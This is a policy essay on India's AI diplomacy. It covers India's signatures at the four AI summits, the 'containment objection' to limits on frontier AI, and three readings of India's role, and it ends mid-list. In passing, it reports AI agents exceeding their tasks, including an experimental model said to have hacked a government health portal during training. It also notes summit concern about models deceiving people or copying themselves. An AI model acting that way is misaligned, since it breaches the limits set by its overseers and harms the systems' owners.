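# India's AI diplomacy: development claims and engagement with frontier AI safety

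## India's position in the argument over limits on advanced AI

India is the world's most populous country and has a great many AI users, but no Indian company builds the most advanced models. Its government has signed statements at all four global AI summits so far, from Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026. Over the same years, Indian ministers have insisted that rules for advanced AI must not close off development to poorer countries. These two positions conflict once someone proposes an actual limit, and observers disagree about whether India then leans towards helping such limits win support, resisting them, or taking whichever position gets it chips, investment and a seat in the negotiations.

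### Frontier AI and restraint

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older systems did one job each. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, and most of these companies are in the United States and China. Training one model takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, which is a major reason so few companies can do it. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, so a country can improve steadily and remain just as far behind.

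Restraint means any agreed limit on developing or releasing frontier AI models. Its advocates fear that these models could help attackers break into networks or make weapons, or could act in ways that their developers cannot stop. The mildest form is a mandatory test that blocks a model's release unless the developer shows that it lacks some dangerous ability. With a capability threshold, governments name the ability in advance, and a developer whose model reaches it must add safeguards or stop. Abilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to the stricter class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers could also agree to slow down, or to stop training models above a certain level for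 a time.

Limits on advanced AI require some way to check that developers comply. Many enforcement schemes track who owns the chips, where they are and how many run together, because chips are physical goods made by a few firms and software is easy to copy and hide. Exporting countries use much the same means to deny chips to countries they distrust. A government that buys its processors abroad may find it hard to tell a safety measure from an export control, since either can lead to a refused licence.

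### The containment objection

The containment objection is the claim that restraint is a way for leading powers to keep other countries behind. As a short argument it runs like this:

1. A limit freezes the present ranking, because the leaders already have what the limit would stop others from building.
2. The leaders write the rules, since they have the laboratories, the testers and the chips.
3. The countries behind pay for the rules in lost growth.
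4. Restraint therefore protects the leaders' position, whatever reason they give for it.

Whether the first premise holds depends on where the limit is set and how it is enforced. Suppose the leaders have reached a capability level of 10 and a follower is at 6. A ceiling of 10 for everyone stops the leaders but still lets the follower advance, so it can close the gap. A ceiling of 8 that exempts the leaders' existing models preserves a gap of at least 2 for as long as the rule lasts. If the leaders enforce a ceiling of 10 by rationing chips, the follower may never get past 6. The objection is therefore weak against a pause at the leaders' current level, but much stronger against a rule that exempts existing models or restricts the supply of hardware.

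India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has responded to the second premise by asking for a say in the rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, he said in October 2026 that no single country can write rules for a technology without borders, and that India would help write them as one of the "top three or top four AI ecosystems in the world". That ranking is generous, since the UN's trade and development body put India tenth for private investment in AI in 2025. Vaishnaw also offered the nuclear industry as the template, because countries had agreed on its principles together. It is an odd precedent for an Indian minister to choose, because nuclear exporters organised after India's 1974 test to withhold goods from countries like India.

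How much growth a country would lose from limits on advanced AI depends largely on whether it wants to build frontier models or to use AI widely. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a conference in New Delhi on 3 December 2026 that India's present focus is AI diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy (Mohan, *Rapid technological advances will make the world riskier, says Jaishankar*). A limit on the next generation of models would leave the current ones on sale, so a country that mainly wants diffusion would lose less than one racing to build frontier models. It would still lose something if better models came later or cost more, or if rules meant for a few giant laboratories spread to small firms.

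The last step of the argument infers motive from effect, and the premises are not enough to support it. A rule can hold back countries that are behind without anyone intending it, and a government can sincerely fear the technology while enjoying its lead. The difference matters in a negotiation because the leading countries can offset an unfair effect with access or money, but a country that has concluded they want to hold it back has little reason to believe the offer.

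The development claim is separate from the containment objection, though the same speech often contains both. It holds that poorer countries are owed access to AI, computing power and know-how, along with room to build their own. Someone can make this claim and still accept limits in return for access, while someone else may raise the containment objection simply to be left alone. Indian official language does not always make clear which position is meant. The national AI guidelines of November 2025 rest on seven principles, and Legal 500's *Board-Approved Algorithms* (2026) lists "Innovation over Restraint" among them. Here "restraint" means caution in regulating AI at home, which is much broader than a limit on frontier models. A government could follow the principle in its own economy and still agree to a ceiling on the few largest systems.

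### Why India's position carries weight

India has about 1.4 billion people, roughly a sixth of humanity, and its software industry employs millions of them, mostly working for foreign clients. It is also one of the biggest markets for other countries' AI models. The American investor Mary Meeker reported in 2025 that India had the largest share of users of ChatGPT's mobile app and the third-largest user base for China's DeepSeek. American companies therefore have a commercial reason to listen to the Indian government. India also depends on those companies, which answer to a US government that issued its own order on AI models in 2026.

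India has no frontier developer. Sarvam AI, an Indian laboratory, launched a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) at the New Delhi summit, and the government-backed BharatGen project launched one with 17 billion that handles 22 Indian languages. Both models are useful, but they do not compete with the leading American and Chinese systems. The government is trying to narrow the gap through the IndiaAI Mission, a March 2024 programme that subsidises computing. For now, a cap on frontier models would not directly restrict any Indian company, but it could affect what India may want to build later and what it can buy in the meantime.

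India also claims to speak for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The New Delhi summit was the first in its series to be held in a developing country. The announcement of Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) described India as a leading voice in the Global South and warned that technology can deepen the divide between nations. India's foreign ministry co-hosts that event, so the description is partly India's own. Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026) places India among the many developing countries that are anxious to get ahead in AI and, now, to have laws to govern it. If other governments do follow India's lead, its view on limiting advanced AI matters more than its computing power would suggest.

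### Strategic autonomy

Strategic autonomy is India's foreign-policy aim of working with rival powers without being bound to any. It grew out of non-alignment, the policy by which Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964, kept India out of both Cold War blocs. India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961. Non-alignment never required equal distance from Washington and Moscow. India signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in 1971 and bought much of its weaponry there. After the Soviet collapse, Indian officials came to prefer the term "strategic autonomy", and India, which had mostly declined to join groups under Nehru, now joins many at once.

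India belongs to several groups that deal with technology, including BRICS, alongside China and Russia, and the Quad, alongside the United States, Japan and Australia. It has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group formed over shared worries about technology supply chains, which has 26 members by Mohan's count. In his December speech, Jaishankar named the Quad and Pax Silica as ways for India to keep up with technical change, and did not mention China's advances.

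India's doctrine of strategic autonomy gives it reason to distrust any limit on advanced AI that a single foreign government would enforce, and to want models of its own. But the doctrine also gives India reason to take part when other countries write the rules, which usually means signing a document. Strategic autonomy alone therefore does not determine how India will vote on a given proposal.

### Who makes the policy

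The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), under Vaishnaw, handles most of the government's work on AI. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, organised the New Delhi summit and is preparing India's first AI law. It is therefore both the industry's sponsor and its likely regulator, and its officials are wary of strict general rules. One told the Hindustan Times (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*) that when MeitY "gets tight, it affects everyone", and that sector regulators should go ahead, as the financial ones have done. Vaishnaw says his government's bias has always been towards innovation, and he accuses Europe of clamping down on new technology too early. But he also wants humans to keep control of AI agents and models, with some means of stopping systems that get out of control.

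Accounts differ on how far the law has progressed. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cites unnamed sources who said that a draft was in its final stages and that the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* cites officials who said that a consultation paper was still in internal vetting and that drafting would begin only after the public had commented. The second account fits better with Vaishnaw's public statements, in which the consultation paper comes first.

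In April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, chaired by Vaishnaw, to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Its remit covers India's position and strategy on AI governance, according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*. An expert committee under MeitY's top civil servant advises the group, and News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) lists India's engagement in international forums among the committee's responsibilities. MeitY's order gives the group ten members from the economic, scientific, telecommunications and security parts of government, but none from the foreign ministry.

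The foreign ministry nevertheless speaks for India abroad. IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reported that the government chose Singh, a junior foreign minister, to lead its delegation to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026. In Asianet Newsable's *Jaishankar Emphasizes Role of Indian Diplomacy in Pervasive Tech Era*, Jaishankar argues that his ministry has a role because technology influences how states behave, and he expects countries to be increasingly tempted to turn a technical lead into results. In a report of the same speech in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026), he recalls that India had to find ways around very strict export controls in its dealings with the United States. Governments then expected to limit technology and use it to build power, he said, whereas now they discuss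 its spread. He also has reservations about that spread, and cited the use of AI by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, as a warning.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's office ranks above both ministries. Modi opened the New Delhi summit in front of more than 20 heads of state and the heads of several frontier AI companies. His office has no seat in the coordinating group, but the National Security Council Secretariat, which serves a council he chairs, has one. The Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's senior scientist, is also a member.

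Indian ministries seldom disagree in public, so the differences between these offices are easier to infer from their jobs than to document. MeitY has the most to gain from light rules and quick investment. The foreign ministry needs goodwill from Washington for access to chips and from the Global South for India's standing, and a proposal for restraint could please one and annoy the other. The prime minister's office benefits from visible leadership, which it can show sooner by hosting a summit than by creating a regulator. The Principal Scientific Adviser does not have to promote an industry or negotiate treaties, and so may be the freest to consider the dangers separately from other interests, but has less power to act on the conclusions.

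### Timeline

- **1–2 November 2023:** India signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI summit, in Britain.
- **March 2024:** The Indian cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission.
- **21–22 May 2024:** India signs a statement at the second summit, in Seoul.
- **10–11 February 2025:** Modi co-chairs the third summit, in Paris, with President Emmanuel Macron of France.
- **5 November 2025:** MeitY releases the India AI Governance Guidelines, which favour amending existing laws over a separate AI law.
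- **December 2025:** MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, says that the government plans no dedicated AI law.
- **16–21 February 2026:** India hosts the fourth summit, which produces the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact (the Summit Declaration).
- **April 2026:** The government sets up the AI Governance and Economic Group.
- **6–7 July 2026:** The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for the first time, in Geneva.
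- **September 2026:** BRICS leaders issue their own New Delhi Declaration (the BRICS Declaration).
- **21 September 2026:** Finland and Norway issue the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- **8 October 2026:** Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on an AI law within a month.
- **23 October 2026:** Vaishnaw says that the risks of AI have crossed a threshold that calls for a law.
- **30 October 2026:** India's telecom regulator proposes AI rules for telecom companies.
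- **November 2026:** NDTV Profit's sources describe a draft AI law in its final stages.

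## Three readings of India's role: support for restraint, opposition to it, or bargaining for access

People who follow India's AI diplomacy explain it in three ways. In the bridge reading, India brings developing countries into agreements on restraint that they would not accept from a Western sponsor. In the amplifier reading, India adds weight to the containment objection, which makes it easier for other governments to refuse limits. In the bargaining reading, India emphasizes safety or development, depending on the occasion, to get chips, models, investment and a seat in negotiations. Few writers hold only one of these views, and some supply evidence for two.

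The summits do little to show which reading is correct, because the statements India signed there oblige it to do almost nothing. A proposal with real obligations would be a better test. Suppose some governments draft a treaty that bars companies from releasing any model above a set level of capability until an independent body has tested it. The treaty also requires member states to report serious incidents to each other, and an international office checks that they do. India's response would depend a good deal on which reading is correct.

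### A bridge to the Global South

The case for India as a bridge begins with the fact that the field of AI safety developed mostly in rich Western countries. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation, described the field's poor record of including the Global South as a flaw. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed. Governments have little reason to enforce rules they had no part in writing, and companies that dislike those rules may be able to move their work to countries that never joined. India is a large democracy that belongs to groups led by the United States and by China, and it has no frontier company to protect. It might therefore persuade governments to accept safety rules that they would ignore if Britain or the EU proposed them.

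*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives the diplomatic version of this case. Its authors work at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank. Nidhi Singh describes the 2026 summit as a moment for India to set out a "third way" between the major AI powers. Tejas Bharadwaj points out that the United States and Britain signed the Summit Declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, and that China and Russia signed it too. He takes this as a sign that India can balance governments with very different approaches to AI.

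*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of how that kind of influence works. Ha-Chi Tran, of the London School of Economics, classes India as a technological swing state, a country with real technical capacity and no exclusive allegiance, which cannot impose rules on others but whose choices matter to the rival powers. Singapore, another of Tran's cases, gains influence by offering audits and certificates that many governments trust. India shapes how the problem is defined, a strategy Tran calls normative intermediation. Governments are unsure which principles should guide AI, so India proposes a phrase that most of them can accept, such as "AI for All". Once the phrase is widely used, powerful countries must also adopt it or lose legitimacy, and by then it has changed which goals count as acceptable.

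Tran's main example is India's 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, which India used to shift the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion. This is awkward for the bridge reading, because critics of the New Delhi summit complain of the same shift. The theory explains how India could change what other governments talk about, but not whether it would use that ability to promote restraint. Tran also says that the paper identifies mechanisms and does not offer a full causal account.

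Better evidence comes from the foreword that Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of Indian AI policy, wrote for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a scientific review that governments launched at Bletchley Park. He highlighted the report's discussion of dangerous capability thresholds and of "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to add a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular ability. He then wrote that India and the Global South also need fair access to computing and data. The foreword does not bind the Indian government, but it combines capability thresholds and access in a single argument, as someone trying to persuade developing countries to accept restraint would do.

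Some Indian commentators want the government to go further. In *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, published in The Indian Express, a lawyer argued that India should support the Finnish-Norwegian Call for Control. The lawyer reasoned that India has a direct interest in safeguards because it uses frontier models heavily, and that its stress on digital sovereignty supports its claim to help write them. Neither the United States nor China had joined the 28 countries behind the proposal, and the lawyer did not think the rest of the world should wait for them. In Hindustan Times, Nanya Sudhir, a former UN development economist, instead urged India to use BRICS to build up audits, training in AI evaluation and rules for AI agents, which would give emerging economies a model closer to their own circumstances.

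Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that countries like India have the leverage for any of this. He told Billy Perrigo in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) that frontier systems come almost entirely from the United States, with a few from China, and so "there isn't any forcing function to coordinate any global conversation". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats his scepticism about middle powers as a distinct strand in the research. It also finds that most of this research concerns AI governance in general and rarely addresses rules for general-purpose models, so both Leicht and his opponents have little evidence.

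Lucia Velasco, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a related doubt in Transformer, asking what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. She and her co-authors have proposed two tracks of talks, one for a core group of leading countries and companies on the safety of advanced AI, and one for a broader group on how the technology could serve the public. India might not get into the first group, and the second would not negotiate limits on AI.

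Defenders of the bridge reading have a reasonable answer, though it is more convincing over ten years than over one. Two governments could restrain today's frontier, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability tends to fall, and once companies in twenty countries can reach the dangerous level, an agreement between two is not enough. Countries that only buy AI can also set conditions on what they buy, and few markets are as large as India's. Several such countries acting together would have more to offer. Punam Singh (2026), in *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*, reports on a proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which middle powers would pool money and data. Her article features Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Bharadwaj uses the same comparison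 for a body that would audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to testing tools. The audit body is more useful for restraint because it would give those countries a part in enforcing the rules, whereas a shared laboratory might only add another developer.

If the bridge reading is right, India would join the testing treaty early, without waiting for Washington or Beijing. It would probably ask for changes, such as exemptions for small developers, seats on the testing body and help for countries that cannot run tests themselves, but would leave the test itself intact. India would then try to recruit other countries, perhaps through a small coalition rather than the United Nations. Constantino Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, expects India to create clubs for AI like the International Solar Alliance, which it co-founded.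 A signature alone would be weak evidence for the bridge reading, because India signs many things. It would be much stronger evidence if Indian diplomats put effort and favours into bringing in Indonesia or Kenya.

### An amplifier of the containment objection

Shortly before the New Delhi summit, the technology lawyer Sanhita Chauriha summed up India's message in the Deccan Herald: "Global AI governance cannot become an instrument of technological gatekeeping." She wanted countries to resist any attempt by the major powers to design rules that entrench their dominance. Xavier, of the Centre for Social and Economic Progress, says the Indian government has a similar fear, that new technologies are being used to freeze the present order and deny rising powers room to grow. Both writers still support some governance. Chauriha's article also calls for guardrails at home, and Xavier wants India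 to lead other democracies in writing rules.

On the amplifier reading, other governments can use statements like these to justify refusing limits. A rich country that refuses limits on its own companies looks self-interested, which does some harm to its reputation. When India says that limits could hold back development, the same refusal begins to look like solidarity with the poor. Any government that doesn't want to be bound can then give India's reason instead of its own. The effect would be the same even if India is entirely sincere and favours some limits.

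This argument has a ready audience. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how countries outside the West have to conform to frameworks, such as the European Union's AI Act, that often overlook their priorities. The Sunday Guardian, an Indian weekly, has argued that the leading countries shape the conditions for innovation elsewhere by regulating access to advanced tools. Governments that already believe this mainly lack a prominent spokesman, and India is seeking that role. Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026) describes India as casting itself as a moral voice for smaller developing countries.

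Most of the evidence comes from critics of the New Delhi summit. Bharadwaj counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration and none in the Summit Declaration, which speaks of "secure and trusted AI". Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, wrote that the turn from safety and regulation towards innovation had reached its logical conclusion in New Delhi. "The word safety keeps missing from the title," Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told a meeting during the summit, and he feared it was missing from the agenda too, Asianet Newsable reported. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* quoted a critic who had heard people in the corridors discuss loss of control and national security more urgently than ever, though the official result left both subjects out.

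Word counts measure attention, and directing attention is most of what a summit can do; the Bletchley Declaration was not binding either. The organisers knew they were shifting that attention. Abhishek Singh, the chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He accepted that the risks were real and said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". That was a fair description of February 2026, but it was out of date by September, when CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* described several incidents of AI agents exceeding their tasks, including an experimental OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government health portal during training.

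The main difficulty for the amplifier reading is that India did not start the move away from safety. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) describe a safety vision diluted over successive summits, each a contest between the host country's interests and the industry's. Brookings, the American think tank, linked the tone of the Paris summit to the first hundred days of Donald Trump's presidency. Days after Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a few months later the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. The United States also did not need India to make its rejection of global governance respectable. According to Perrigo, the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

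That objection is strong for Washington but weaker for other governments. The governments that matter most to the amplifier reading are the undecided ones, which cannot risk talking like Kratsios but might well talk like Jaishankar. India also had a part in the drift, having co-chaired the Paris summit. Indian commentators have claimed the change as an achievement, which makes it hard for India to disclaim all responsibility for it. The Week's *Pragmatic ethics* (2026) credited the New Delhi summit with shifting world debate from "risk-obsessed regulation" towards development.

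A second difficulty is that much of what India says is compatible with limits. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Jaishankar said that countries should be free to create AI models in line with their national priorities, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Countries could keep that freedom under a mandatory test, but not under a ceiling that exempts the leaders' existing models. It is unclear from this statement which kind of rule he had in mind, and someone who opposes all limits could quote it against even the mildest.

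An India of this kind could resist the testing treaty without voting against it. Its delegates could say that it was too early for a treaty, or that the draft neglected development, and ask to move the talks to a forum where a few objectors can block agreement. They could also propose that tests be voluntary, or that each country decide for itself which models to test. Xavier notes that India has been a reluctant participant in UN-centred technology governance, and sometimes an active opponent, and that it has at times sided with China and Russia in internet forums and over the UN cybercrime convention. The amplifier reading also requires other delegations to cite India's grounds when they decline the treaty. If India instead accepted the duty on leading developers and demanded only access, that would count strongly against this reading.

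### Bargaining for chips, models and a seat

Konark Bhandari, also of Carnegie India, recommends bargaining openly. His essay in Singh and colleagues' collection argues that India should stop trying to be self-sufficient in everything and look for bottlenecks between AI progress and its effects in the world, where other countries would come to depend on India. One candidate is packaging and testing central processors, which data centres increasingly need. This work is less demanding than making the most advanced AI chips. India could use such a position to get better terms from the powers that control frontier AI. Bhandari thinks India should hurry, because those terms may get worse as frontier AI grows. He regards joining Pax Silica as a good start.

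The Indian Express' *If India wants to play 'landlord' in AI ecosystem* argues that India gives too much away. Foreign cloud companies get tax relief until 2047, and Indian states compete to offer them cheap land, water and power. But the hardware is imported, most of the jobs end when construction does, and the models that run in the data centres may be foreign too. The headline says that a landlord must charge rent. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (2026) extends the idea to AI governance as a whole, which it expects to emerge from repeated bargains over access, safety and public use.

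These writers would like India to bargain harder. Others think it has been bargaining all along, and for rather little. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* found the government content with a seat at the table and investment from technology companies it had once criticised. The organisers' priorities lend this some support. One of the three goals Abhishek Singh listed for the summit was to project India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". By Nidhi Singh's account, the event brought over $200 billion in investment announcements. The American delegation also seemed to tailor its pitch to India. Kratsios used the name of India's foreign-policy doctrine to sell chips, telling middle powers that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable" if they bought American systems.

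In the bargaining reading, India needs processors and models that foreigners control, and in exchange it can offer things they want: users, engineers, sites for data centres and diplomatic support. Diplomatic support is the easiest of these to give, particularly when India only has to agree to a form of words. India can therefore sign a safety statement one month and a statement on sovereignty the next without any contradiction between them harming its interests.

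India may not be able to get much this way. In Tran's account, South Korea has real leverage because it makes over 60% of the world's memory chips. When American export controls threatened its factories in China, it obtained waivers, although these depended on the goodwill of the US government. India controls no comparable chokepoint, as Tran acknowledges, and Bhandari's essay is about how to get one. India could threaten to shut out American models, but its own software industry would be among the first to suffer if it did. This weakness is not evidence against the bargaining reading, and it may even explain why India offers statements and hospitality where a country with more leverage would make threats.

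A more serious problem is that the bargaining reading can explain any outcome. If India signs a treaty, it must have been offered enough, and if it refuses, the offer was too small. The reading is useful only if it specifies in advance what India wants in return, and predicts that India's position will change after an offer but not after news of danger alone. The evidence on this is mixed. Vaishnaw's promise of an AI law in October 2026 followed a run of incidents with AI agents, which looks more like a response to danger than a bargain. However, he was announcing a domestic law, which his ministry can write to suit itself, and India might treat a promise to foreign governments differently.

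If India were bargaining for access, it would praise the testing treaty's aims, delay joining, and let the sponsors know that it wanted export licences for chips, guaranteed access to models, and a place on the testing body. Tran's analysis of South Korea suggests why delay would help: early commitments are hard to reverse, and a government that has not yet chosen can still be courted. India would also watch Washington closely, since the United States has more to give than Finland or Norway, and would probably stay out of a treaty that Washington opposed. If the United States and China reached their own agreement, the kind of bargain Xavier calls New Delhi's worst nightmare, India's consent would be worth much less, and India would probably ask for less and hurry to join.

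### Where the readings part

The bridge and amplifier readings concern India's effect on other governments, while the bargaining reading concerns India's own motives, so it can overlap with either of them. If India is bargaining, it might act as a bridge when offered good terms and as an amplifier otherwise. Seven questions help distinguish the three readings.

1. Did India weaken the summit texts or widen their support? It may have done both, since ninety-two countries endorsed a declaration from which the word "safety" had gone. Brookings (2026) took the American signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal structures. If dropping the word was the price of that signature, and the signatories later accept something firmer, India looks like a bridge. If India wanted the word out anyway, or the text remains the most that anyone will sign,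 the critics have the better case.

2. Does India's experience of nuclear and missile export controls drive its policy on AI? The amplifier reading is most plausible if officials see every proposed limit as another supplier regime. But the same experience could teach that it is better to be inside when the rules are written, which would favour the bridge reading. A bargaining government would bring up the past when it wanted a concession and leave it alone at other times.

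3. Does technology denial harden India or draw it towards Washington? In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to its frontier models for almost three weeks. By November the government was considering whether to ask defence and aerospace users to avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That could be the start of a general distrust of foreign controls, safety rules included. It could also be ordinary insurance by a country that had joined Pax Silica in February and means to stay. The two look much alike at first, and the difference would appear in whether India also becomes less willing to sign things.

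4. Would limits at the frontier cost India anything? CNA cites ministry sources who said that there was "no reason" to pause India's AI research, because India is not at the frontier. In the same article Ravi Venkatesan, who founded the Institute for Human Flourishing, an Indian research body, warns that domestic restraint would slow Indian firms while foreign companies went on selling to Indian customers. He is probably right, but this is an argument against slowing the use of AI in India and does not touch a cap on the largest developers. If such a cap would cost India little, a refusal needs some other explanation, such as distrust or a wish to be paid. If the cost is high, India could refuse out of plain self-interest.

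5. Can India contribute safety work of its own? A bridge that brings only signatures is less useful than one that also brings testers, data on failures in Indian languages and a working institute. Bharadwaj treats a proposal at the New Delhi summit for a shared store of safety-testing tools as evidence of India's commitment. Brazil and Japan chaired the working group that produced it, however, so India's share of the credit is uncertain.

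6. How does India answer concrete proposals? This evidence should weigh more than speeches, because an answer to a real proposal can cost something. The wording of India's amendments matters as much as its vote. A request for seats on a testing body and a request to make the tests voluntary both appear in the record as reservations, and they would have opposite effects on restraint.

7. Do other developing countries follow India? Agreement is not enough to show it. Malaysia's foreign minister told the same UN debate in September that the Global South could not simply become a destination for data centres, and he had Malaysian reasons for saying so. China is also competing for these governments through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which had 29 founding members in July 2026. Both the bridge reading and the amplifier reading need India to have followers. If it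 has few, its position on restraint matters mainly to India and to the companies that sell there, and bargaining is the only one of the three roles left to it.

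## What India signed at the four AI summits

India had put its views on AI risk into an international text before the first AI summit. It chaired the G20 in 2023, and the declaration leaders adopted in New Delhi that September contained a short passage on AI. The leaders listed matters governments had to address, among them human rights, transparency, fairness, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. They also promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that would maximise the benefits of AI and take its risks into account.

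Less than two months later, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park. It repeated the G20's list and promise about innovation almost word for word. The British drafters may have copied the passage without Indian prompting, because diplomats like to reuse language that governments have already accepted. But some of the declaration's reassurances to countries worried about over-regulation came from a text the G20 negotiated under India's chairmanship.

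### Bletchley and Seoul

The rest of the Bletchley Declaration went much further than the G20 had. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intentional or not. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. None of this was binding. The declaration also welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity, but it did not mention chips or computing.

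Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior IT minister, told the meeting that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on social media and should not do the same with AI. Vaishnaw has usually taken a less cautious line since.

In December 2023 India hosted a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, whose 29 members include the United States and the EU but not China. Ministers adopted a declaration that governments should mitigate the risks of advanced AI and that researchers everywhere should have fair access to computing and data. India's later position combined the same two aims. Modi warned the meeting that terrorists could get hold of AI tools and called for a global framework that would include a protocol for testing high-risk and frontier AI. This comes close to a mandatory test, the mildest form of restraint, but Modi did not say who would run the tests or whether developers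 could ignore them.

India is on one of the two lists of signatories from the Seoul summit of May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, all representing rich economies, agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. India was in the middle of a general election, so its absence from this group is weak evidence about its views. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. India is on that list, as the copies in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) show. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is on neither list.

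The ministerial text is the strongest India has signed at any of the summits. The ministers described severe risks from models that could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models built in their countries. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

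Signing this placed little burden on India. It had no frontier developer, so the outside evaluations would apply to other countries' companies, and an ambition to develop proposals does not set a limit. But India accepted that some capabilities are dangerous enough to need a threshold, and that governments should help decide where to set it. Indian diplomats would now find it hard to argue that the idea of a capability threshold is just a device for keeping India down.

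Sixteen companies also agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

### Paris

France played the main role in the third summit, in February 2025, but Modi co-chaired it with Emmanuel Macron. Abhishek Singh of MeitY and the French diplomat Henri Verdier co-chaired the working group on AI governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, along with international organisations, technology companies and civil society groups. The group's task was to map the field and find points of agreement, and its subjects included safety frameworks.

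The summit's main statement prioritised access to AI, openness, competition, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. It mentioned safety in a list of desirable qualities and in a paragraph commending the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The only risks the signatories undertook to address were those to the integrity of information. The statement did not include the threshold proposals that ministers had planned in Seoul. India had signed that plan and then co-chaired the summit at which it lapsed, so India bears some of the responsibility, though France ran the preparations.

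Developing countries did a little better in Paris than at the earlier summits. The founders of a new platform for public-interest AI promised projects on data, models and computing. Modi told the summit that governance had to deal with risks and build trust, but also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest.

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement, according to a report in Business Standard (2025). Britain and the United States refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Bharadwaj, in Singh and colleagues' collection, reports that Britain found the statement unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. Vice-President J. D. Vance wanted to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity, and attacked European regulation as excessive. A longer section on dangerous capabilities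 might have helped persuade Britain to sign, but probably not the United States.

### New Delhi

India was the sole host of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. It drew hundreds of thousands of people, whereas Bletchley had been a small closed meeting, but some attendees told NBC News that they saw fewer of the officials and executives who make policy (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026).

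The official text of the Summit Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section for each of seven "chakras", the Sanskrit word for wheels that the organisers gave to the summit's themes. Each section is attached to at least one initiative:

- **Democratising AI resources:** a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to the basic resources needed to develop AI.
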